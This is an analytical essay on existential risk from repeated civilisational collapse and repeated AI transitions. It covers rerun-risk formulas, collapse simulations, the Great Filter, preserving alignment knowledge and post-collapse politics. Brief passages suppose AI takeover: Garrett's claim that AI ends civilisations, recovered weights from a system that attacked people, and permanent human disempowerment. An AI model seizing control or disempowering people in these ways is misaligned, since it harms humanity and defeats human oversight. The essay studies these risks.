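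The length of a delay matters as well as its probability. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a war that delays AGI by five years, and a 0.3 percent chance of a collapse that delays it by a thousand. The war adds half a year to the average arrival date, while the collapse adds three years. The collapse hardly changes the median, however, because it happens in only 0.3 percent of cases. A forecast that gives only a median date can therefore look almost the same whether or not it accounts for collapse.

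### How war could speed AI up

War has also driven technology forward. The United States built an atomic bomb about three years after its army took charge of the project. The army also paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate the paths of shells. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, which helped manufacturers learn to make them cheaply. But the Second World War also set computing back in Germany, where an Allied air raid in 1943 destroyed the Z3, a pioneering computer that the engineer Konrad Zuse had built in Berlin.

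A government that thought AI would decide a war could spend far more than private investors, take chips from less urgent uses and approve power stations quickly. It would also have little patience with the voluntary pauses that some AI companies announced in 2026. Such a push would speed up AI development if chip factories kept running, but money cannot quickly replace lost factories. Suppose AI used a fifth of the world's leading-edge chips before a war over Taiwan, and only a tenth of production survived. Even if every remaining chip went to AI, its supply would be half what it was before the war.

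Fear of war has already led the United States to subsidize chipmaking. In 2022 it approved $52 billion, largely to depend less on Taiwan. Newsmax reports that chips made in America cost over 25 percent more, so at first a given budget buys at least a fifth fewer of them. The new fabs would become much more valuable if Taiwan's stopped production. A long standoff without fighting would probably speed up AI development the most, since rival governments would spend heavily while every fab kept working.

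## Models of repeated collapse and repeated AI transitions

After a successful AI transition, a catastrophe could cause people to lose their aligned AI. If they later rebuild the technology to make more, they may have to go through the transition again. MacAskill explores this possibility in a draft essay on the EA Forum about rerunning the time of perils. He wrote it in about a day with heavy use of AI tools, and most of its probabilities are illustrative.

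### One setback

If a nuclear war destroyed most industry before anyone had built AGI, humanity would still have to make the transition to AGI only once, though the war might make that attempt safer or more dangerous. If the same war happened after a successful transition, humanity would have to make a second attempt, which could fail.

MacAskill's model needs three probabilities:

- p is the chance that the first attempt ends in existential catastrophe.
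- q is the chance of a catastrophic setback after a successful first attempt.
- p₂ is the chance that the second attempt ends in existential catastrophe.

For the second attempt to end in catastrophe, the first must succeed, a setback must follow, and the second must fail. The chance of all three is (1 − p)qp₂. Adding the risk from the first attempt gives the total:

p + (1 − p)qp₂

The part after the plus sign is rerun risk, which MacAskill calls Sisyphus risk. The formula assumes that survivors always reach AGI again and that there is at most one setback.

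MacAskill takes p from Ord's estimate of existential risk over a century, one in six, or about 17 percent. He sets q at 10 percent and p₂ equal to p. Out of 1,000 histories, 170 then end in catastrophe at the first attempt. Of the other 830, 83 suffer a setback, and about 14 of those end in catastrophe at the second attempt. Rerun risk is therefore about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total to 18.4 percent.

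Ord's 17 percent estimate covers risks from all causes, and AI accounts for only about 10 percentage points of it. If p and p₂ are both 10 percent, the rerun risk falls to 0.9 percentage points. Using 17 percent makes sense only if a rebuilt society would also face the other dangers again, such as engineered pandemics.

Rerun risk makes a much bigger difference to the estimate for nuclear war. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. MacAskill supposes a 5 percent chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after AGI, and a 10 percent risk on the second attempt. Multiplied together, these add 0.5 percentage points, so the total risk from nuclear war rises from 0.1 to about 0.6 percent. For engineered pandemics, a 10 percent chance of a setback would add about one percentage point to Ord's 3.3 percent estimate of the direct risk.

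If getting through the transition makes the long-term future safe, a setback with a p₂ of 10 percent reduces that future's expected value by a tenth. By this measure the setback is a tenth as bad as extinction, not counting the harm to people living at the time.

The second attempt could also be more or less dangerous than the first. MacAskill thinks society is on course to handle AI unusually well, though by a low standard, so a later society would probably do worse. With a 5 percent risk now, a 20 percent risk on the second attempt and a 10 percent chance of a setback, rerun risk is 1.9 percentage points, nearly two-fifths of the original risk. If the disaster made survivors more careful, the second attempt could instead be less risky than the first.

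### Any number of setbacks

A society that gets through its second transition could suffer another setback. If p and q are the same every time, each attempt ends in existential catastrophe with probability p, in a setback with probability (1 − p)q, and in lasting safety with probability (1 − p)(1 − q).

Let E be the chance that existential catastrophe happens eventually, after however many attempts. A setback returns civilisation to where it started, so from there the chance is E again:

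E = p + (1 − p)qE

Solving this for E gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With p at 17 percent and q at 10 percent, E is 18.5 percent, barely more than the 18.4 percent for a single setback. If q were 50 percent, E would be 29 percent, and civilisation would make 1.7 attempts on average. E approaches 100 percent as q does, however small p is, because civilisation keeps returning to the same danger until one attempt fails.

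Neither formula allows for the possibility that survivors never rebuild. If 5 percent of setbacks were permanent, E in the first of these cases would rise from 18.5 to 18.9 percent. Repeated attempts would still add more risk (about 1.5 percentage points) than permanent collapse (about 0.4).

The formula also shows whether it helps more to make each attempt safer (lowering p) or to prevent setbacks (lowering q). A small cut in p lowers E in proportion to 1 − q, and an equal cut in q lowers it in proportion to p(1 − p). Cutting q is therefore better only when p(1 − p) is greater than 1 − q. If p is 10 percent, q must be above 91 percent.

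The table shows the fall in E from a one-point drop in p, divided by the fall in E from a one-point drop in q. Where this ratio is below 1, a one-point drop in q reduces E more.

| | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5% | 18.9 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| p = 10% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| p = 25% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| p = 50% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Reducing p usually matters more than reducing q by the same amount, because p applies to every attempt, while q matters only by creating extra ones. But the two reductions may not be equally hard to make. If the same effort would lower either figure by 1 percent of its current value, and p is 10 percent, preventing setbacks is the better choice when q is above about 53 percent. If preventing wars cost a tenth as much per percentage point as making AI safer, the two would be about equally good uses of money even with p and q both at 10 percent.

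### Chance and uncertainty

These formulas treat each attempt as independent. A commenter on MacAskill's draft objected that this may not be true of alignment. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Each has a 50 percent chance of landing tails on the first toss. If both land heads, the chance of tails on the next toss is still 50 percent for the fair coin but zero for the trick coin. Similarly, if alignment is either workable or not, surviving the first transition is evidence that it is workable.

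Suppose there is a 12.5 percent chance that alignment is so hard that every attempt carries an 80 percent risk, and that otherwise there is no risk. The risk on the first attempt is 0.125 × 0.8, or 10 percent. Out of 1,000 worlds, 125 are hard, and 25 of those survive the first attempt, along with all 875 easy ones. Hard worlds make up 2.8 percent of the survivors, so the risk on a second attempt is about 2.2 percent.

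In general, if m is the average risk on the first attempt and v is the variance, which measures how widely the possible risks are spread, the risk on a second attempt is

m − v / (1 − m)

In this example, v is 0.07. If every world had the same 10 percent risk, v would be zero and a second attempt would be as dangerous as the first.

In this example, if the chance of a setback (q) is 10 percent, the added risk from a rerun is 0.9 percentage points under pure chance and 0.2 points under uncertainty about the type of world. The gap widens when setbacks are more common. If q is 50 percent and there is no limit on the number of attempts, total risk rises from 10 percent to 18.2 percent under pure chance, but only to 11.1 percent under uncertainty about the type of world.

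MacAskill accepted the objection but replied that it also weakens the case for working on alignment today, since that work cannot help where the outcome is already fixed. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if alignment is bound to succeed, wars and pandemics become the main remaining threats.

The objection holds for any part of the risk that depends on a fixed fact, such as whether a training method works on superintelligence. It does not cover mistakes that only a careless society would make. If each attempt in the example also carried a separate 5 percent risk from carelessness, the total risk would be 14.5 percent on the first attempt and 7.1 percent on the second. The second attempt would then be about half as dangerous as the first, instead of about a fifth as dangerous. A rebuilt society might also use different methods, which would make the first success weaker evidence.

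Someone today should expect the lower figure for a second attempt, even without assuming that survivors would remember how the first society aligned its AI.

### What counts as a setback

Commenters on MacAskill's draft questioned his 100-year threshold for a setback, because losing even ten years could force people to repeat much of the time of perils. One suggestion was to define a setback as any catastrophe that takes a society from having aligned superintelligence to having none.

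This definition would make q larger. If there were a 5 percent chance of losing a century and a further 10 percent chance of a smaller disaster that still destroyed every aligned system, q would be 15 percent instead of 5. But after a smaller disaster, many of the original engineers might still be alive, so the second attempt would probably be safer. If p₂ were 10 percent after losing a century and 2 percent after a smaller disaster, the smaller disasters would add less than half as much risk as the century-long setbacks, even though they were twice as likely.

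Alignment may also be only partly solved when the disaster comes. Society would then lose less than if it had a complete solution, but it would not yet have got safely through its first transition. The formulas allow only for complete success or catastrophe, so they do not cover this case.

### Following civilisation through more stages

Earlier models on the EA Forum covered what happens between a collapse and the next time of perils. *Update: an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, by the forum user Arepo, has seven states: extinction, preindustrial, industrial, the current time of perils, future times of perils, multiplanetary and interstellar. Arepo dates the current time of perils from 1945 and treats it separately because later ones might differ. An earlier version also had a state for survivors struggling to stay alive, but Arepo removed it, mainly because Rodriguez concluded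 that people would almost certainly get through it.

The model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. For example, a preindustrial society might have a 90 percent chance of industrialising and otherwise die out, while an industrial one might have a 95 percent chance of reaching a time of perils. From there, it might have a 60 percent chance of reaching safety, a 30 percent chance of falling back to preindustrial life and a 10 percent chance of extinction.

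If S is the chance that a society in the time of perils eventually reaches safety, then

S = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95 × S

This makes S about 81 percent. A preindustrial society's chance of eventual safety is 0.9 × 0.95 × 81, or 69 percent, so a collapse during the time of perils lowers the chance by 12 points. If a society that had already reached safety somehow collapsed to the same level, it would lose 31 points. MacAskill's distinction between setbacks before and after the transition appears here too, but the earlier setback still does harm because the survivors may never recover.

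Arepo proposed two more detailed versions. In one, the chances change with each collapse, for example because earlier civilisations have used up coal and phosphorus. If every civilisation leaves less for the next, humanity has a limited number of attempts, and saving resources may help more than speeding up recovery. A nuclear war would then be worse than a pandemic with the same death toll, because it would also destroy metals and machines that later societies could have used.

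The other version tracks progress through the time of perils year by year, so it can include small setbacks. Arepo considers a depression that sets progress back ten years when the yearly risk of a major catastrophe is 0.2 percent. The delay adds about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If such a catastrophe makes humanity 20 percent less likely to succeed, the depression lowers the chance of success by about 0.4 percent. That is a small loss compared with extinction, but depressions are far more common.

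*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* takes a related approach, using transition rates instead of fixed time steps. A society that leaves the time of perils at a rate of 1 percent a year stays there for 100 years on average, so the model can estimate when something will happen as well as whether it will.

Arepo treats settling other star systems as the main source of safety, while MacAskill's formula treats aligned superintelligence and reasonably good world government as enough. Arepo suggests representing MacAskill's argument in the same model by replacing "multiplanetary" with "after AGI". The models can help two people find which assumptions they disagree about, but they can't show who is right, because users have to guess the probabilities. A chain with fixed probabilities also assumes that outcomes are pure chance. If some of the danger is instead uncertainty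 about a fixed fact, the chain overstates the risk of later attempts.

### The 2026 simulation

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for civilisation over 1,000 years. They ran each scenario 200 times and measured its duty cycle, the share of time that civilisation was active. The average duty cycle ranged from 38 to 100 percent across the scenarios. In seven of the ten, civilisation collapsed in every run.

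Each run starts with a level of technology, T, and a stock of resources, R. While civilisation is active, the same rules apply every year:

1. T rises by a fixed amount.
2. R falls by a fixed amount, δ.
3. Civilisation collapses if R reaches zero, or if a random disaster strikes, which has a fixed yearly chance h.

When civilisation collapses, it keeps only a fraction of its technology, and its resources drop to zero. It stays inactive for a set number of years and then restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

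In the scenario called Living with the Land, civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. It then stays inactive for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. Six of these 124-year cycles fit into the rest of the 1,000-year period. In total, civilisation is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38 percent of the time, the lowest result in the study.

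This result follows almost directly from numbers that Blanco and colleagues chose. They describe their values for collapse and recovery as "not based on empirical observation" and meant for exploring contrasting futures. Living with the Land is supposed to be a low-impact society, yet they gave it the highest rate of resource use of the ten scenarios. Golden Age and Out of Eden use up no resources and face no random disasters, so they could not have collapsed. The 200 runs mostly vary the inputs by around 5 percent, which shows the effect of small errors in the guesses but not large ones.

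The main finding was that resource use and the share of resources restored after a collapse usually had the largest effects. Blanco and colleagues suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important as preventing existential hazards. The model's rules make such a result very likely, because resources never grow while civilisation is active, better technology never makes them last longer, and civilisation counts as active as long as it has any resources left. In Living with the Land, restoring 80 percent of the original stock instead of 10 percent would raise the active share from 38 to 70 percent.

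Resource use matters even more. If the same society used less than 0.6 units a year, its 600 units would outlast the simulation, and it would never collapse. Blanco and colleagues found several sharp thresholds like this, where a small improvement made a large difference. Some of them exist only because the simulation stops after 1,000 years, so a society that would run out of resources in year 1,010 counts as fully successful.

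Random disasters matter most in the Sword of Damocles scenario, where civilisation has enough resources for 1,600 years but faces a 0.5 percent chance of disaster every year, so the first collapse comes after about 200 years on average. The order of importance therefore depends on which danger a scenario is designed to make severe.

The amount of technology lost in a collapse had almost no effect, because nothing else in the simulation depends on the technology variable, T. A civilisation that loses 80 percent of its technology restarts on the same date, with the same resources, as one that loses none. Real survivors of such a loss would probably take much longer to rebuild. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that technology affects which resources people can use, and suggest linking the two in later work.

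The simulation also does not model an AI transition separately. It includes AI misalignment only as one of several possible disasters behind h, and civilisation always restarts afterwards. The simulation can illustrate how often a society might have to rebuild, but it cannot estimate the extra existential risk from building superintelligence again.

### What the silence of the sky can show

Astronomers have found no confirmed sign of technology from another civilisation, an absence often called the Great Silence. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that there must be a Great Filter, an extremely unlikely step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads across the Galaxy. If the filter lies early, perhaps at the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it lies later, most civilisations like ours fail, and ours may too.

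We cannot tell from the silence where the filter is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that civilisations are rare, that they are common but short-lived, or that they are common, long-lived and easy to see. Suppose also that a search would certainly find nothing in either of the first two cases, and would find nothing only one time in ten in the third. After a search finds nothing, the probability of each of the first two cases rises from 33 to 48 percent. The silence is a reason to worry more about short lifespans, but an equally strong reason to think that civilisations are rare.

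Finding traces of ancient life on Mars would suggest that life starts easily, which would make a later filter more likely. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the idea behind many proposed early filters, that intelligence could evolve only through several extremely improbable steps. If it is right, there is less reason to think that intelligence is rare, but we would still need to explain why we have found no sign of other civilizations.

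Searches for other civilisations have been limited. In *The Case for Technosignatures*, Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) estimate that even the full Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope, might detect the combined radar of a civilisation like ours only within a few parsecs (roughly ten light years). The lack of detections is therefore much better evidence against civilisations that fill the Galaxy than against ones like our own.

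Repeated collapse does not explain well why we have not detected other civilisations. Blanco and colleagues suggest that many civilisations may be inactive for much of the time and so harder to find, but even in their worst scenario, a civilisation is active 38 percent of the time. At that rate, about 380 of every 1,000 otherwise detectable civilisations would be active at any moment. Some traces also outlast a collapse. The industrial gas CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 140 years, so roughly half of it would remain after a century of inactivity.

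Wright and colleagues add that if the survivors rebuild, a collapse interrupts a civilisation's signals but does not limit its total lifespan. To act as a Great Filter, a catastrophe would have to stop nearly every civilisation permanently.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is this filter. He argues that any technological civilisation is likely to develop superintelligence before it can live securely on several planets. Either the superintelligence destroys its makers, or they destroy themselves first, for example in a nuclear war that military AI helps to start. He suggests that technological civilisations therefore last only about 100 to 200 years.

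Garrett's calculation uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which detectable civilisations appear by the time they last. With optimistic assumptions, about one appears in the Galaxy every century, so a lifespan of 100 to 200 years means that one or two exist at a time. This fits the lack of detected signals, but so do many other assumptions. Garrett notes that biologists often suggest much lower odds for life and intelligence. If the combined odds were one in a million instead of his one in ten, the Galaxy would usually have no detectable civilisations, with an average of 0.1 at a time, even if each lasted a million years, so AI would not be needed to explain the lack of signals.

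The filter would also have to stop almost every civilisation. If 99 civilisations out of 100 lasted 200 years and the other lasted 10 million, the average lifespan would be about 100,000 years. At Garrett's rate, about 1,000 civilisations would then exist at a time, nearly all of them very old. Any of these could have had time to spread across the Galaxy.

Another problem with an AI takeover as an explanation is that the AI might survive. Garrett himself says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with advanced AI and self-running industry would not send out at least some quiet probes. These could serve many goals, including preserving knowledge and studying life elsewhere. For Garrett's proposal to work, AI must nearly always end the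 civilisation that builds it, and then nearly always disappear or stay hidden.

A year later, Garrett (2025) offered another explanation, in which civilisations survive. *Blink and you'll miss it* assumes that a technology becomes a million times more advanced between when we could first detect it and when we no longer could. That is about 20 doublings, so a civilisation would be detectable for about 100 years if its technology doubles every five years, but for only about 20 years if AI shortens the doubling time to one year. At the same optimistic rate of one new civilisation per century, we would usually find none, even if every one survived superintelligence and lasted millions of years.

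## What a rebuilt society would know and value when it reached AI again

In the models of repeated AI transitions, the user supplies the risk of a second attempt as a number. In practice, that risk would depend on how much the rebuilt society knew about aligning AI and how its people and governments behaved once they could build it again. It could be much lower than today's if engineers inherited a proven alignment method and had no rival to beat, or far higher if they inherited only the designs for powerful AI and their country was preparing for war.

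### How long the old files would last

MacAskill expects survivors to lose nearly everything the old society knew about alignment unless someone makes a special effort to preserve it. Most of that knowledge is in digital files, such as papers, code, laboratory notes and model weights, and digital storage does not last well without power.

A solid-state drive stores each bit as a small electric charge, which slowly leaks away while the drive is unplugged. SNIA's *NVMe SAS SATA Endurance White Paper* gives the industry's minimum standard, which requires an unplugged consumer drive to keep its data for a year at 30°C and a data-centre drive for three months at 40°C. Dell's *Data Retention Occur with SSD or Nvme Drives* explains that the three-month minimum is for drives that have used up their rated life. A new drive can typically keep its data for up to five years, according to *Data Retention*,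 a manufacturer's data sheet. So MacAskill's warning that drives may start to lose data after a few years is sound.

Hard drives store data magnetically and keep it for longer, but their moving parts wear out, and reading them after decades of disuse may require a clean room. The computers would decay too, as capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. Even a perfect copy of a model's weights is useless without working chips and the right operating system, drivers and software libraries. Some programs also cannot start until they have checked their licence with a remote server. MacAskill thinks there is very little chance that a later society could simply switch an old aligned AI back on.

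Several people who commented on his draft were more hopeful. One pointed out that a file can outlive any device because people can keep copying it, much as genes outlive every body that carries them. Similarly, according to an Intel technical note, Solidigm's *App note SSD Data retention*, a single drive that can hold data for a year will keep it indefinitely if someone rewrites it at least once a year. A village with solar panels and a stock of old laptops could preserve thousands of papers this way at almost no cost.

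Nobody could make new laptops after a catastrophic setback, so the village would eventually run out of working ones unless industry recovered first. If the last salvaged machine failed after 50 years and recovery took 200, someone would have to move the files to paper or film within the first 50, when most people had more urgent problems. Copying is therefore a good way to preserve the files through a short collapse, but not a long one.

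Another commenter thought that a society which tried hard to save a superintelligent AI would probably succeed, because the AI could advise people on how to preserve it for the first couple of decades. This is most plausible after a pandemic, which would leave power stations and data centres standing. After a nuclear war, there might be no electricity to run the AI.

### The people who know how

The old society would lose tacit knowledge as well as files. Alignment researchers know from experience which training tricks work, what has failed and why, and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. Suppose 2,000 people have these skills and a catastrophe kills 99 percent of humanity at random. About 20 of them would survive, scattered across the world without telephones. Many of those 20 would die of old age before anyone could build a computer. Until then, they couldn't train apprentices through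 practice, because there would be no models to work on.

One commenter replied that the most important ideas in AI would fit into a small book, if readers were willing to work out the details themselves. That is probably true of how to train a language model. The claim is harder to judge for alignment, because nobody yet has a method they know will work on superintelligence. MacAskill's argument concerns a society that has already found one, but the method might take ten pages to explain or ten thousand. It might also depend on something its inventors never noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank.

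Survivors' descendants would have strong reasons to look for such a book. Historians would be fascinated by a civilisation more advanced than their own, and investors could make fortunes by learning which of its inventions had paid off, so both would work hard to decipher old drives. The descendants would also know early on that people had once built AGI, which would give their governments far more warning than today's have had. But investors would favour knowledge that makes money, and their search for it could bring AI sooner.

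Survivors might also rediscover alignment methods, because some of today's methods closely resemble the ones that make AI capable. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a system towards the answers that score best. They can improve its mathematics by scoring whether its solutions are correct, and can teach it to behave in ways people approve of by basing the score on people's opinions of its behaviour. A society that had discovered the first use would probably soon think of the second. But if these methods fail on superintelligence, the method that works may be quite different, and a society could build very capable AI without discovering it.

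### Knowing how to build AI but not how to align it

The worst case may be a society that keeps the designs for powerful AI but loses the knowledge of how to align it. Suppose a rebuilt society needs 20 years of experiments to learn alignment after it makes its first good chips. If it had to invent AI from scratch, reaching AGI might take 30 years, so it would learn alignment first. With the old designs, it might be able to build AGI in ten years, and would then have to wait another ten or risk building it without knowing how to align it.

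The commenter who raised this danger also saw a case for the opposite view. If chips were the last requirement to be met, a society with the old designs could spend years studying small models before anyone had enough computing power to build a dangerous one. A society without the designs might already have plenty of chips when it discovered how to build AI, and could then go from weak AI to superintelligence very quickly. The old designs would therefore be more dangerous if people found them after chips had become plentiful.

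Survivors might also recover a model without knowing how it had behaved. After a failed AI takeover, the best-preserved weights could belong to the system that had attacked people. An archive of AI models would therefore need a clear record of how developers had tested each one and what had gone wrong.

### What the Arctic Code Vault would save

The best-known attempt to preserve software for the distant future is in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* reports that the company, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, copied every active public project on its site on 2 February 2020. The copy holds 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film. The film should last up to 1,000 years, but that figure comes from simulated ageing tests by Piql, the film's developer, according to New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic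 archive*.

Most of the data is stored as compressed patterns of dots, which readers would need a computer to decode. GitHub's guide, quoted in IFLScience's *an apocalypseproof arctic vault has just received 21 trillion byes of code*, says that decoding the data without one would be possible in theory but "very tedious and difficult". This is a serious drawback for survivors who want to make steel, but a minor one for alignment, since nobody needs to align AI before they have computers. Every reel also includes a guide that people can read by eye. A later deposit, described in GitHub's *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure doomed*, added the text of Wikipedia in five languages and the "Tech Tree", a collection of works, mostly readable by eye, on computers and the technologies behind them.

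The bigger problem for alignment is that the vault, in its present form, would help a later society build AI more than align it. The snapshot should include PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main free tools for building neural networks, because both were active public projects in early 2020, but it predates most research on aligning large language models. GitHub also left out binaries (files that are not readable text) larger than 100 kilobytes, except from its more popular projects, so the vault probably holds few trained models.

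Film could hold a large model. The reels average about 113 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would take about nine reels, or more if its weights compressed less well than code.

Survivors would also have to know that the vault existed, and GitHub worries more about this than about the film. It put the reels in a 1,400-kilogram steel vault etched with art so that whoever found them would see that they mattered. It also placed a selection of the code in libraries on three continents. A printed alignment library would be easier to find. A thousand 20-page papers would fill 50 400-page volumes, and hundreds of libraries could keep a set. MacAskill recommends acid-free paper or microfilm, either of which can last for centuries in decent conditions.

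### Whether a rebuilt world would be democratic

A rebuilt society could ignore even a good alignment manual. Nick Beckstead, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that superintelligence would be much more likely to be misaligned if less thoughtful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. He feared that a catastrophe could lead to such a world by striking open societies hardest. Nobody fully understands why science and tolerance have advanced so quickly in recent centuries, so he compared humanity to someone caring for a sapling with no experience of trees, who cannot be sure that it will still grow tall after losing 40 percent of its branches.

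MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He thinks the world is more democratic today than it would usually be if history were rerun, so a fresh start would probably turn out worse, just as someone who has rolled a five will probably roll lower next time. In the comments on his later draft, he admitted that others had challenged this view and that he did not find the case for it very strong.

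In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) thinks both are too confident. His example is a nuclear war that begins because one country is losing the race to superintelligence and leaves fewer than a billion people alive. The war would devastate America and Europe, but also Russia and China. The places likely to suffer least, such as Australia and New Zealand, are unusually democratic. His reply is strong for nuclear war, though he relied partly on AI models to identify those places. It is weaker for a pandemic, which could spread to all of them.

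He also argues that democracies grow faster in the long run, so a democracy would probably be the first to rebuild industry. He cites *Why Nations Fail*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson credit lasting growth to institutions that include most people. But *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) quotes a summary of their theory, which adds that exploitative governments can also produce growth while a country is far behind the technological frontier. Survivors copying the old world's machines would be in much the same position. China has already shown that a country can develop advanced technology without becoming a democracy.

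To see how often democracy arises, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it had learned from earlier democracies. He checked the borderline cases himself. Democracy seemed to have begun independently about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America and in Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico. He calls this weak evidence, because the scoring is messy and democracy might have appeared with industry anyway.

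Four in 74 is about 5 percent. If 36 isolated societies survived and each had that chance of becoming democratic, the probability that at least one would do so is about 86 percent. But if each were equally likely to reach AI first, the chance that the first was a democracy would still be only 5 percent. That chance could be much higher in reality, since democracy can spread, survivors would remember it, and any society that reached AI again would be industrial, unlike most of the 74. The count is therefore good evidence that democracy can start more than once, but weak evidence about who would build AI.

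OscarD expects a rebuilt civilisation to be democratic, though he agrees with MacAskill that it would probably be less democratic than today's. He thinks the memory of democracy would help if recovery took up to a few centuries, but perhaps not if it took thousands of years. A commenter, Denkenberger, replied that even a temporary change could become permanent, because AGI built during a bad period might adopt and preserve that period's values, or help a worldwide dictatorship stay in power for ever.

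Democracy may also help societies recover from a catastrophe. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing literature review on collapse, reports that societies with wider political participation have tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. But it warns that democracies are somewhat in decline, so a future catastrophe might strike a less democratic world than today's.

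Democracy alone would not make AI safe. The number of rivals may matter as much as how each one is governed. Two democracies that feared each other could still race to build AI, while a dictator without rivals might go slowly for fear of losing control to a machine. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay notes a minority view that more authoritarian government could make safeguards easier to enforce.

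### Whether people would still trust one another

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill also predicts that people would be less cooperative, trusting and open to new moral ideas after a catastrophe. He gives no evidence for this, though it is easy to imagine. OscarD agrees that ruthless people might do best at first by looting, but he expects communities that work together to do better within a few years.

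After the Black Death, surviving peasants in England gained higher wages and more freedom to move. Yet during the epidemic, townspeople in Strasbourg and many other cities massacred Jews, whom they accused of poisoning wells. The same disaster can weaken an unjust system in one place and lead to atrocities in another. Beckstead adds that the Black Death came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it cannot show whether a disaster of that size would interrupt such progress now.

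In a 2022 EA Forum discussion, *odds of recovering values after collapse*, readers considered 100 worlds that collapse and later regain their technology. One guessed that values would end up better in 55 of them and worse in 45, which suggests that he or she was unsure. Another argued that modern values are partly luck, since the Nazi or Soviet empires could have become dominant. A third replied that a different history might have brought economic equality or vegetarianism much earlier. OscarD observes that people in every age tend to approve of the values they grew up with, as the Romans probably did.

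### Whether catastrophes teach caution

Survivors might be more careful with dangerous technology because they had seen what it could do. Governments can learn from a disaster. After the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed the law so it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Early in 2020 it was testing for Covid-19 on a large scale while many richer countries were still struggling to start.

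In a footnote to *how to make the future better*, MacAskill calls the benefit of such warnings "real but also limited". He claims, without citing a source, that the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19, and that people seem to trust vaccines less. In 2025 members of the World Health Organization did adopt a pandemic agreement, but the United States stayed out of it.

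The record after wars is also mixed. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War to prevent another, and the Second began less than twenty years after the League's first meeting. The United Nations followed. France and Germany, which had fought three wars in seventy years, placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority and have been at peace since. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly, but the world's nuclear arsenals more than doubled over the next 25 years.

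Beckstead thinks that people mostly learn to guard against the disaster they have just had. People often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic as a reason to prepare for disease, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. On GiveWell's blog, a commenter suggested that a disaster caused by failed cooperation would teach countries to cooperate on other problems too, but Beckstead doubted it because wars had not made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

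If he is right, the cause of the collapse matters a lot. Survivors of a failed AI takeover would have good reason to fear AI, while survivors of a nuclear war might blame the enemy and want powerful AI for protection. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay points out that most countries with nuclear weapons developed them during a war or a tense rivalry, and argues that war makes governments accept more risk. It concludes that wars usually lead to more wars, though it allows for exceptions such as the founding of the United Nations.

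Any lesson would also have to last until people could build AI again. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, a stone put up after the 1933 tsunami carries a warning not to build houses below it. The residents obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their homes. Other towns on the same coast had similar stones, but people built below them. The warning in Aneyoshi had to last 78 years, and one about AI might have to last for centuries.

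A setback might also give people more time to improve their institutions before AI arrived. This would help only if the setback delayed technology more than social progress, and Beckstead saw no reason to expect that. He judged that, overall, a catastrophe would do more harm than good to humanity's prospects, but admitted that this would be hard to justify formally.

The evidence is much better for the decay of drives than for the character of a future society.

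| Judgement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Unplugged solid-state drives lose their data within years | Industry standards and manufacturers' data |
| Alignment skills would disappear with the people who have them | Losses of other specialised skills, such as making Fogbank |
| People would rediscover alignment along with capable AI | The overlap between today's methods, but only intuition for superintelligence |
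| Democracies would lead the recovery | Climate models of where people would survive, and disputed economic history |
| Survivors would be less trusting and cooperative | Mostly intuition, with historical examples on both sides |
| Survivors would guard against the same kind of disaster | Several modern cases, all lasting less than a century |
| Survivors of other disasters would be more careful with AI | Intuition |

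## Whether AI makes collapse more or less likely

AI could push rival governments towards war or help someone make a biological weapon, but it could also help people stop epidemics and police treaties. Some of the dangers may arrive well before the protections, so timing matters as well as whether AI does more good than harm overall.

An AI disaster can be terrible without being a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes. In extinction, nobody is left alive. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may stay healthy and rich, but they lose any real influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to regain it. An AI takeover that left every factory running would be disempowerment without collapse. A cyberattack that blacked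 out most of the world for a year could be a global collapse, but it would not be any of these three outcomes if the survivors rebuilt.

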